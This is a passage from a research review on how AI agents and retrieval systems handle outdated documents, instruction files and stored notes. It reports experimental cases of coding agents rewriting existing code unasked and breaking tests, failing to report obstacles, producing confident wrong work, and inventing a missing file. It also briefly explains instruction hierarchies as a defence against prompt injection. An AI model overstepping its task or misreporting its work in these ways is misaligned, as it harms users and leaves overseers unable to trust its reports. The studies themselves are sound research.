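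Retracted research papers pose a similar problem, because old copies carry no retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that 82 to 88% of them had not been retracted. The models had no internet access, so the study tested what they had learned in training, not how they use search results. But it suggests that an agent that finds an old copy will rarely recognise that the paper was retracted unless it checks elsewhere.

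### Why a date is not enough

HoH's prompts included the current date, the date each document was last changed, and a request for an up-to-date answer. The errors in its tables occurred despite these aids. Ouyang and colleagues did not run the same test without dates, so the benefit of adding them is unknown.

Ahmed and colleagues tested more directly whether models take dates into account, using 50 of their reversals. They showed a model the same old document and question twice, changing only the stated date of the question from one when the old recommendation still applied to one when it no longer did. With dates alone, Qwen 2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, these two models switched in 47 to 50 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

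It makes sense that dates alone failed, because a publication date doesn't show whether anyone has since withdrawn the advice. A ten-year-old guideline may still be in force, and one from last month may not. An expiry date does show this, but someone has to add it to the old document when the rule changes.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried reordering search results with a formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about a replacement

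Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. Suppose a search for a company's hotel allowance finds policies from 2019, 2022 and 2025, and none mentions a replacement. The 2022 policy has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.5, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.65. The 2025 policy has a similarity of 0.76 and a recency of 1, so it scores 0.88 and ranks first. If someone uploads the 2022 file again and the system dates it 2025, its recency becomes 1 and its score rises to 0.90, which ranks it above the current policy.

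In the experiment, accurate dates lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, but 53% to 61% of answers still failed. Most of the benefit disappeared when dates were missing. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document. *TimelyRAG* (2026), which proposes a similar method, adds that reordering works best when the first search has found the right version.

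Favouring new documents can also cause the opposite error. Someone checking an old tax return needs the law that applied at the time. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a study of French tax law, says the main failure is returning current law regardless of the date in question. Language models show this bias too. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations each scored above 70% on cases governed by a new law and below 25% on cases governed by the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old law. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 33% at its highest.

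Sometimes no single version of a document contains the whole answer. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a builder who asks which grade of concrete to use for an underground station. Documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 all match the question, and the builder has to follow a chain of deletions and replacements through all three. The station needs Grade 40, but separate retaining walls may remain at Grade 30.

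*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on amended rules of this kind, using 644 customs documents from Bangladesh. With retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 94% of questions about a single document, but only 62% of questions that required finding the version in force on a given date. Giving it the source documents directly raised the 62% only to 64%. Even GPT-5.2, which did best on these questions, scored 75%, so better search would not have removed all the errors.

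The models did worst when the prompt included a confident statement of the wrong version. None gave a fully correct answer more than 27.6% of the time, even with the right documents in the same prompt. Sobhani and colleagues gave no credit for an answer with the right rule but the wrong effective date, so the models may not have accepted the wrong version in all the other cases.

### Agents that can search again

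An agent that suspects a document is outdated can search for a newer one, which the models tested on HoH could not do. Searching helps, but it brings in more conflicting pages. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models with web search on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly, compared with 48.6% without search. Many of the questions came from a set that its designers had revised until leading models failed, so these rates do not apply to everyday questions.

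To find the cause of each error, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the agent had retrieved the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only that evidence. If it now answered correctly, they put the other search results back and asked again. If the error returned, those results had misled the model. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such distraction was a bigger problem than failed searches.

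Hu and colleagues also criticise *HoH* for making the task too easy. Nearly all of its misleading documents are older than the correct one, so a model can succeed by always choosing the newest. Their test adds newer pages that answer a slightly different question, and old claims republished with a new date. For example, an unreliable site might report in 2026 that artists are tied for the most wins of a particular Grammy award, although the tie ended in 2024. They found that tests made up mainly of outdated pages make the task look substantially easier than it is.

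This suggests that the effect *HoH* measured has shrunk in newer models, at least where the dates are correct and the user wants the latest answer. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because most later tests use different questions and scoring. The reference answers in tests also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked those in their collection, they found that 86% of the errors came from changes in the world.

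An agent must also realise that it needs to search. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight agents on recent deaths and departures from office in *BlindToChange*. For example, they asked directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. They separately asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. An agent failed the second request if it recommended Hoare.

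With their makers' search tools and a high effort setting, most agents answered nearly all the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, GPT-5.4 avoided naming the dead person 92% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 69%. At low effort, all three scored between 54% and 59%. In further tests with a shared search tool, most failures involving deaths occurred because the agent had made no search that could have revealed the death. Phukan and colleagues kept only requests that had led the agent to name the person every time without search, so ordinary requests would produce fewer such errors. The outdated facts came from training rather than from documents, but an agent that does not check what it learned in training may be no more likely to check a policy it has retrieved.

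A second search can also return the same old text. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put unique codes on web pages they controlled, changed the pages and checked which version appeared in later answers. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, even for different users, and largely ignored the sites' instructions about how long to keep them. Corrections appeared in answers 30 minutes to a day or more late. That delay matters little for a hotel policy that changes once a year, but it matters for an emergency notice.

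Developers can easily miss such delays when they test a system. *ChurnBench* (2026) points out that a frozen collection of documents cannot produce a stale answer, because nothing in it changes. It therefore simulates company data that changes over time and records the correct value at each moment. Even then, the choice of what to vary matters, because if a system refreshes an item every day, its copy is about a day old whether the system first stored the item yesterday or four weeks ago.

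## Experiments with coding agents given outdated instructions

Coding agents usually follow an outdated convention in an instruction file, even when all the existing code contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu found that two agents did so in 90.1% of their choices. One agent nearly always reported the conflict but still mostly followed the file. An outdated path does less damage, because it leads to an error and the agent looks elsewhere. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents real instruction lines containing outdated paths. The agents still fixed almost every bug, but they wasted some effort and never corrected the file.

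### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to report progress with `print` or with a logging library. In every project, the existing code used one convention throughout and the instruction file specified the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the file specified one convention in some projects and the opposite in others, so a model that preferred logging regardless of the instructions would have matched the file about half the time.

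The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. They received only the feature request, which did not mention conventions. Each agent attempted every project twice unchanged and twice with an extra sentence, described below, for a total of 320 runs. The table shows the results of the runs without the extra sentence.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
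|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed that the code conflicted with CLAUDE.md but treated the code as wrong. In one final reply, it listed four modules whose logging and other conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". It followed the file at least half the time on every kind of choice except those about money and configuration.

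Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one of them, the agent replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings, and the project's original tests could no longer import it. The original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. Xu and Wu restored those tests before running them, so the failures do not prove that the agent left the project inconsistent. It may have updated its own copies of the tests. But nobody had asked for the change, and any other program that imported `Column` would have stopped working.

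It is less clear whether following the file was a mistake. A `print` rule in a project full of logging looks the same whether the rule is years old or the team adopted it this morning. Xu and Wu decided which side was outdated, and the agents could not ask because they ran unattended. The 90.1% therefore measures which source agents follow when the file and the code disagree, rather than how well they recognise stale text. The files were also much worse than typical real ones, since they were wrong about every convention the task involved.

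Some real conflicts have a clear answer. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, an interface library, one of its skill files still described the dashboard as using version 18. For 13 days, the file instructed agents to avoid React 19 patterns.

### A wrong standard compared with none

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had reported the same preference two months earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They gave agents a document with ten engineering rules and existing code that broke either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every rule the code broke. The trials covered three models in one agent program, plus a second agent program.

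In some of these trials, the document described good practice and the code was poor, so any competent programmer might also have followed the document. In others, Mohammadi and colleagues paired good code with a document that described poor practice, and the agents still followed the document. For example, the existing code stored money as whole cents, while the document required division into decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors.

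Another experiment compared a wrong document with no document. It had three conditions of ten trials each, and the existing code used the better form in all three.

| What the agent had besides the code | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A correct standard | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| A wrong standard | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That follows for a file in which every rule is wrong, but most files are a mixture. Suppose a share *s* of a file's rules is wrong, and agents follow every rule:

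- With the file, agents choose the better form in a share 1 − *s* of decisions.
- Without the file, they choose it in 0.33 of decisions.

Keeping the file and deleting it give equal results when *s* is 0.67, so deleting the whole file helps only if more than two-thirds of its rules are wrong. If four of 40 rules are stale, keeping the file gives 90% and deleting it gives 33%. Deleting only the four stale rules gives about 93%, and correcting them gives 100%. The calculation assumes that one wrong rule does not affect how agents treat the others. The trials in which the code broke only four of the ten rules support this, because agents followed the contested and uncontested rules alike.

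With only the code to guide them, agents used the better form just 33% of the time, even though they could read working examples of it. A maintainer who deletes a stale rule therefore cannot count on agents to pick up the current convention from the code.

### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute the preference to the way each source reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, directly after the system prompt in which the agent's maker sets its general behaviour. Xu and Wu say that Claude Code introduces the file with a note that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". The existing code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

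AI companies train models to put instructions ahead of tool output as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file that the agent will read. In the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool messages have "No Authority", so a model should ignore commands in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for making models follow this order more reliably. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score for doing so from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests.

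On this account, a stale line ranks high because it is in an instruction file, even though it only describes how the code used to look, while the current code ranks low because the agent reads it as tool output. The emphatic note in Claude Code is not necessary for the effect, because Codex CLI adds no such note and followed the file more often than Claude Code did.

The account is plausible, but the ranking does not strictly require the behaviour. The ranking concerns commands, and a module that uses logging contains no command to the agent. An agent could treat the module purely as information and still infer that the `print` rule is out of date. The Model Spec allows for this, since an instruction "suspected to be mistaken" does not apply.

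The experiments also did not isolate the effect of how the text reached the model. Mohammadi and colleagues put their rules in STYLE.md, an ordinary workspace file that presumably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did, yet the agents still followed the rules over the code. The tasks seem to have told the agent to read STYLE.md, which could have given the rules the authority of the user's request. But agents may also defer to written rules because they are explicit, wherever they appear. Mohammadi and colleagues do not identify the cause.

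*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) adds support by placing contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's input. Across nine older models, project files, system prompts and user requests tied for the highest priority, above tool and skill descriptions. However, a tool's description explains how to use the tool and is separate from what the tool returns, so this experiment did not compare instructions with code either. A direct test would put the same outdated line in the instruction file in some runs and in a file that the agent happens to open in others.

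Models newer than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol exist, but they will not necessarily handle outdated instruction files better. If the ranking is the cause, training a model to resist prompt injection could also make it more likely to follow an outdated file.

### A sentence that puts the code first

Xu and Wu tested a remedy that relies on the same ranking. They added one sentence to the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects. The sentence instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. Because following the code is now an instruction too, the agent no longer has to choose between instructions and code.

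The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, with 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI. Neither agent rewrote existing code, the tests passed in all 160 runs, and both agents always reported the conflicts they found. The size of the effect is surprising because Anthropic describes project rules as having higher priority than user-level ones. Perhaps the agents followed the user-level sentence because it addresses this exact situation, while the project's `print` rule does not cover what to do if the code conflicts with it.

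In all 40 projects, however, the file was outdated rather than the code. If the file is right and the code is wrong, an agent that follows the precedence sentence will copy the faulty code. In the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues where the document described good practice, the existing code handled money badly, but the document required whole cents and the agents wrote correct code every time. With the precedence sentence, they would presumably have repeated the rounding errors, although neither study tested this combination.

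How often the precedence sentence would do harm depends on the kind of line it is applied to. Most of the broken dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found had never matched the code, and many seemed to describe the code a team wanted. With such rules, the precedence sentence would often lead an agent to follow the code when it should follow the rule. In the project that had banned the MUI library and was still removing it, an agent given the sentence could reasonably add another MUI import.

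The precedence sentence is better suited to lines that merely describe the code. Xu and Wu also distinguish these lines from rules. A rule to run the tests before committing remains valid whatever the code looks like, whereas a statement that the project uses `print` can be checked against the code. They suggest that model makers train models to do such checks, but developers write both kinds of line as commands, which makes them hard to tell apart. Until models can do so, a team with an unfinished migration could state in its instruction file that the ban applies even though older code breaks it. That line addresses the conflict as directly as the precedence sentence does, but it is not yet known which of the two an agent would follow.

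A more cautious version would keep only the request to report inconsistencies. This would change little for Claude Code, which already reported them, but Codex CLI might start telling users about conflicts it now doesn't report.

### Three outdated lines from real repositories

Mehtiyev and colleagues did not write their own outdated instructions. They searched active public repositories for lines that had been correct until the code moved, and chose three:

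- **A test command.** The AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a program for analysing Python code, lists a command that runs the tests in `tests/ifds`. The developers moved those tests in July 2026.
- **A procedure.** The instructions for adding a component to aghub, a project in the language Rust, name a folder that has since moved to another package. A second instruction file in the same repository already gives the new location.
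- **A code location.** The instructions for cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, name a file whose contents the developers have moved to another file.

Developers edited the pyflow file twice, the aghub file four times and the cog file 13 times after a line in each went stale, but didn't correct the stale line. This fits the finding that developers mostly either fix a stale path on the day it breaks or leave it.

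The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, to fix them. They tested each bug with the stale line left in place, corrected, and removed. They ran each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

| Line | Used old path: stale | Used old path: corrected | Used old path: removed | Bugs fixed: stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
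| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

Across all versions, the agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, so a study that counted only successes would have found no effect.

Whether an agent used a stale line depended on the task. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so agents used the outdated command in nearly every run. No bug in cog required the file that the outdated line named, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, the result depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report mentioned only the general area, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the correct module.

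Removing an outdated line was less effective than correcting it. Without the aghub line, agents guessed the old folder from the project's structure in a quarter of runs. Without the pyflow command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and needed as many steps as it did with the stale command.

### A test command that ran no tests

One of the pyflow bugs was a reversed condition that made a test fail. Sonnet searched the code, read the relevant file and corrected the condition the same way under all three versions of the line. The runs differed only in how Sonnet then checked the fix.

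With the stale line, the agent ran the documented command on `tests/ifds`. The folder no longer existed, so the test program, pytest, ran nothing and returned an error code. But the agent had piped the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. The shell normally reports the result of the last program in a pipe, and `tail` had succeeded, so Claude Code recorded the call as a success.

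The printed text still showed that no tests had run, and the agent needed two more calls to get a valid check. It made three calls in total, compared with one when the line was corrected and two when it was removed.

Runs like this were common. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests. Haiku also discarded the error message in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. The failure looked like normal operation, as it did when the hospital's alerts stopped appearing, but here the evidence was usually on the screen.

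Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest some safeguards but did not test them. Developers can turn on the shell setting `pipefail`, which reports an error if any of the linked programs fails. An agent could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure, and the program that loads an instruction file could flag any paths in it that do not exist.

### What the stale command costs over 500 sessions

With the stale command, Sonnet used an average of 7.8 tool calls per task, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. Two extra calls are trivial in a single session, but the total depends on how many sessions reach the line:

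wasted calls = sessions × share that reach the line × extra calls each time

If a team runs 500 sessions before anybody notices the stale line, and all of them run these tests, the line wastes 500 × 2 = 1,000 calls, at two per session. At 5.8 calls per task, about 170 bug fixes would take the same number of calls. If only a tenth of the sessions run these tests, the line wastes 100 calls. A stale line that no task needs, like the one in cog, wastes no calls.

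The repair is a one-line edit. Even if an agent needed ten calls to find the new folder and check the correction, the edit would have saved that many calls after five sessions that reached the line. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe this as technical debt, the programmers' metaphor for postponed maintenance, with the edit as the principal and the extra calls as the interest.

The figure of two calls is fairly uncertain because it comes from eight tasks in one repository, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. For the procedure, both models needed about two extra calls when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function. The calculation also leaves out the worst outcome, in which an agent mistakes an empty test run for a successful one and delivers a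 faulty fix. The planted bugs were easy, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often that would happen in harder work.

### Why nobody hears about the stale line

Agents used an old path in 133 runs and found the current one in 130 of them, usually by searching the repository, and usually within two calls. Their final replies mentioned the outdated path in only 21 of those runs, and none suggested correcting the instruction file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

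Leaving the file alone was defensible, because the task was to fix a bug. An agent that edits whatever looks wrong can do more harm than one that does too little, as Codex CLI's rewrites show. Failing to mention the problem is harder to defend. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the problem while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. By the end of the session, the problem presumably no longer mattered to the task.

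A developer who read a session's full transcript might not trace the problem to its source either, because the agents referred to the instruction file before using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs. DEC's staff had a form for reporting XCON's mistakes and a named person who received it, while an agent's workaround stays in a transcript that few people open.

Models vary greatly in how readily they report a problem. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed the facts a task required, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did, and produced confident but wrong work each time. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of its eight trials.

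### Why a wrong convention does more harm than a wrong path

Developers repair outdated paths sooner than outdated rules because a wrong path causes an error, and the same difference affects agents. If an agent uses `print` in a project that uses logging, no error occurs, so nothing forces it to reconsider. If the test folder named in its instructions is missing, it has to search, and it finds where the tests are. An agent can therefore recover from a wrong path without a precedence rule, but it needs one to choose between two conventions that both work.

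The harm from a stale convention also accumulates in the code, whereas a stale path leaves no trace in the finished work. For four of the eight pyflow bugs, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch, whichever version of the line they had. But if a project had eight modules that use logging, and agents added eight more that use `print`, half of the project would agree with the outdated rule. The precedence sentence would then be much less useful, because the existing code would no longer have a single convention to follow. However, a reviewer can see a stray `print` in a proposed change, but cannot see wasted tool calls.

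### How closely agents follow instructions in ordinary work

Agents follow their instructions less uniformly in ordinary work than in the constructed conflicts. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked instructions from 621 versions of instruction files against 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

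Huang and colleagues gave 12 models realistic coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models obeyed between 72% and 86% of the rules, and between 66% and 79% of those that went against their usual behaviour. These figures are approximate because another language model judged most of the results, and a different judge often disagreed with it. Still, they suggest that an agent given dozens of rules neglects some of them, though an agent given four or five contested conventions may not.

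An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm that stale instructions cause. An outdated test command that agents run in every session affects every session, whereas an outdated rule that they never follow has no effect. Maintainers with little time would do best to check the commands that most tasks use, as Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend.

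## Experiments with agents' own outdated notes

In experiments, agents often fail to keep their own notes current. In *STALE*, the best model answered only 55% of questions correctly after a later event had made an earlier statement invalid. Checking old notes whenever new information arrives helps a great deal but uses many more tokens. Stored conclusions are especially hard to maintain, but linking each one to the facts that support it prevents most errors when the links are complete.

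### A bicycle and a broken leg

*STALE* contains 400 scenarios set in long conversation histories of about 150,000 tokens. In one, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop making plans that assume the user cycles to work. In half of the scenarios, including this one, a change in one fact undermines a different fact. In the rest, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

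Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. For the cyclist, they are:

- Does the user still commute by bicycle? This tests whether the model recognises the change.
- Since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bicycle? This tests whether the model challenges a false assumption.
- What is a good commuting plan for this week? This tests whether the model acts on the change without a reminder.

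The table shows average results across the two kinds of scenario. The plain models read the conversation history itself. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that stored notes from it, and both used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognised the change | Challenged the assumption | Acted on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
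| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The questions with a false assumption are a somewhat harsh test, because a bicycle may need maintenance while its owner's leg heals, and an assistant could reasonably write the plan. The commuting question is a better test of practical harm, and Gemini still failed 37% of questions of that kind. When asked directly, it detected 69% of changes in which one fact undermined a different one, compared with 92% when both statements concerned the same fact.

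Newer models may do better, but larger ones won't necessarily. Although Qwen3.5-27B scored about twice as high as the 9B version, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that greater size can make a model rely more on stale notes.

### Checking old notes when a new one arrives

Storing the new fact was not enough because LightMem usually kept the outdated note as well. When new information arrived, LightMem found the related old note in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. It later retrieved the new information for about two-thirds of the planning questions but still answered 79% of those questions incorrectly.

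*STALE* also introduces CUPMem, a memory system that makes this decision explicitly. When the user mentions the broken leg, a language model reviews the old notes about health and about anything an injury might affect, such as commuting. It keeps each note, marks it stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it still scored only 37.5% on acting on a change, well below Gemini's score without a memory system.

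CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Higher spending alone did not ensure a high score, since A-Mem cost $0.38 and scored 5.1%.

*TRACE* provides a partly independent check, using a larger Qwen model on 60 episodes from the harder half of *STALE*. CUPMem scored 80.6% and used about 2.0 million tokens per episode. TRACE's own method, which waits until an agent returns to a task before deciding which notes still hold, scored 58.9% with 0.5 million. Three other methods scored 30 to 33% with about 0.22 million. CUPMem thus got two to three times as many answers right as those three methods, but used about nine times as many tokens.

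### Two versions of one fact

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests a simpler case, in which a store contains an old and a new version of the same fact. It uses Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the store might hold one sentence placing the cyclist Peter Sagan on the team Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one placing him on TotalEnergies. As in *HoH*, a question about his current team matches both sentences about equally well. Across 468 such facts, ordinary similarity search ranked an old version first 53.0% of the time.

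A common remedy is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. Murshed then gave two models the top five sentences without their dates and asked them the question.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen 2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Old version overwritten | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

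Reordering doubled the share of searches with the current version on top, yet Qwen's answers got worse. The old version was still among the five sentences, and Qwen had no dates showing which was newer. When Murshed reversed the order of the sentences, putting the top one last, reordering helped Qwen by 13.9 points instead of hurting it by 22.9. Qwen probably tended to use whichever version came last, which was the old one when reordering put the newer one first.

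Another comparison confirms that the leftover versions caused the errors. Two methods returned the same top sentence for all 468 questions and differed only in the other four sentences they returned. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly when those four included no leftover versions, and 32.7% when they included some.

### The price of each remedy

Showing the year beside each sentence raised Qwen's score after reordering from 32.9% to 95.7%. This takes almost no extra work, and it worked better than dates did in *HoH*, where the models read longer passages. But it only works if the dates are correct and the memory system passes them to the model. Mem0, a widely used system, returned no such dates, and Graphiti recorded them but left them out of its default search results.

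Overwriting the old version works without dates if the notes arrive in order, and it roughly halved the size of the store. The difficulty is recognising that two sentences describe the same fact. Matching full names ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, that share fell to 16.9%. A looser name matcher raised it to 71.4%, and also applying that matcher to the question raised it to 83.1%.

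Overwriting can also destroy correct information. In a smaller test on 150 facts, Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model edits the stored notes closest to each new one. When Qwen made the edits, the search results no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts, because Qwen had deleted notes about people and organisations that the new note didn't mention.

Marking an old note as invalid is safer than deleting it, but only if the search uses the mark. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search did not use the marks and ranked the current version first only 34.7% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83.3%.

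For isolated facts, it may be enough to keep only the latest value of each. In *TEPA* (2026), this rule gave 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% when the store kept everything, and the paper's more elaborate system did no better on this test. But *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold* (2026) found that a similar rule scored 94.0% on questions about one fact and only 66.5% on questions that combined several.

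### One revoked key and two outdated notes

Keeping the latest value fails completely when a stored conclusion becomes false and no newer note about it exists. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software publishing. The library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is digitally signed with the key onyx v4. In session 1, an agent checks all three and notes that they pass.

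In session 23, the user mentions a security notice that the key has been revoked, and the agent updates its note about the key. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library.

| Note from session 1 | Still true in session 29? | Did anything update the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Key onyx v4 passed | No | Yes, the security notice |
| Model aspen v3 passed | No | No |
| Library grouse v2 passed | No | No |

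An item passes only if its own check succeeds and everything it depends on passes. Writing 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the library's status is the product of three values:

library × model × key = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 in session 1

library × model × key = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 after session 23

The request named only the library, so the search returned the note recording that the library had passed and nothing about the key. The agent published the library without checking it again. All three notes had been true when the agent wrote them.

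In simulated histories with GPT-6 Luna, agents published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away from the item and 71% when it was at least three steps away. Showing the agent a note about the failure helped only partly. Among items that the agent judged from an outdated note alone, it published 645 of 657 (98%) when it had seen nothing about the failure and 199 of 318 (63%) when it had seen a note about it.

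Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Tether. When the agent stores a conclusion, Tether records what that conclusion depends on. Before the agent reads its notes, a program follows these dependencies through all the notes and blanks any conclusion whose support has failed. In the example, it would blank the notes on both the model and the library, and the agent would check the library again before publishing. Tether reduced the 62% to 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Blanking every conclusion after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

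The method depends on complete links. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check, and the agent recorded almost all of them. When the user stated dependencies two checking sessions later, agents published 22.1% of the failed items. Longer chains are more vulnerable. If an agent misses each link with probability *p*, the chance that a chain of *d* links is broken is:

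1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

If each link had a 10% chance of being missed, a two-link chain like the library's would be broken 19% of the time, and a five-link chain 41% of the time. Dependencies often go unstated in real conversations, a case the simulations didn't cover.

*PACMI*, which has the same lead author, adds that some outdated notes should stay available as history. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant should stop suggesting Sydney restaurants but may still need to say where the user used to live. The paper's evidence that following dependencies helps is weaker. The researchers supplied the links by hand, and following them reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

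### How far this resembles a changed rule

The revoked key resembles the rule interactions in XCON. XCON's rules for adding a repeater were correct, but they relied on a cable length that another rule could get wrong. Likewise, the key made the note about the library false, but it doesn't appear in the note. In both cases, someone who looks only at the faulty result can't see the cause. A map of dependencies helps with both problems, and Tether's links do much the same job as the map of rules that Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed for the Hubble program.

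Unlike XCON, an agent stores its conclusions. XCON worked out each order afresh from its rules and parts data, so a corrected part description affected every later order.

Notes are easier to repair than rules, however. A person had to work out how to rewrite a broken XCON rule, whereas a program can blank the note about the library, and a single check will show whether the library passes. A mistaken link only causes an unnecessary check. Tether followed the links in less than a tenth of a millisecond per request, so the size of the store was not an obstacle at this scale.

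Recording the links is the harder part. Unlike a truth maintenance system, an agent has to extract the reasons for its conclusions from a conversation, and less capable models do this worse. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the notes and acted on them, agents using Tether still published 30% of the failed items.

### An agent that can check only two notes

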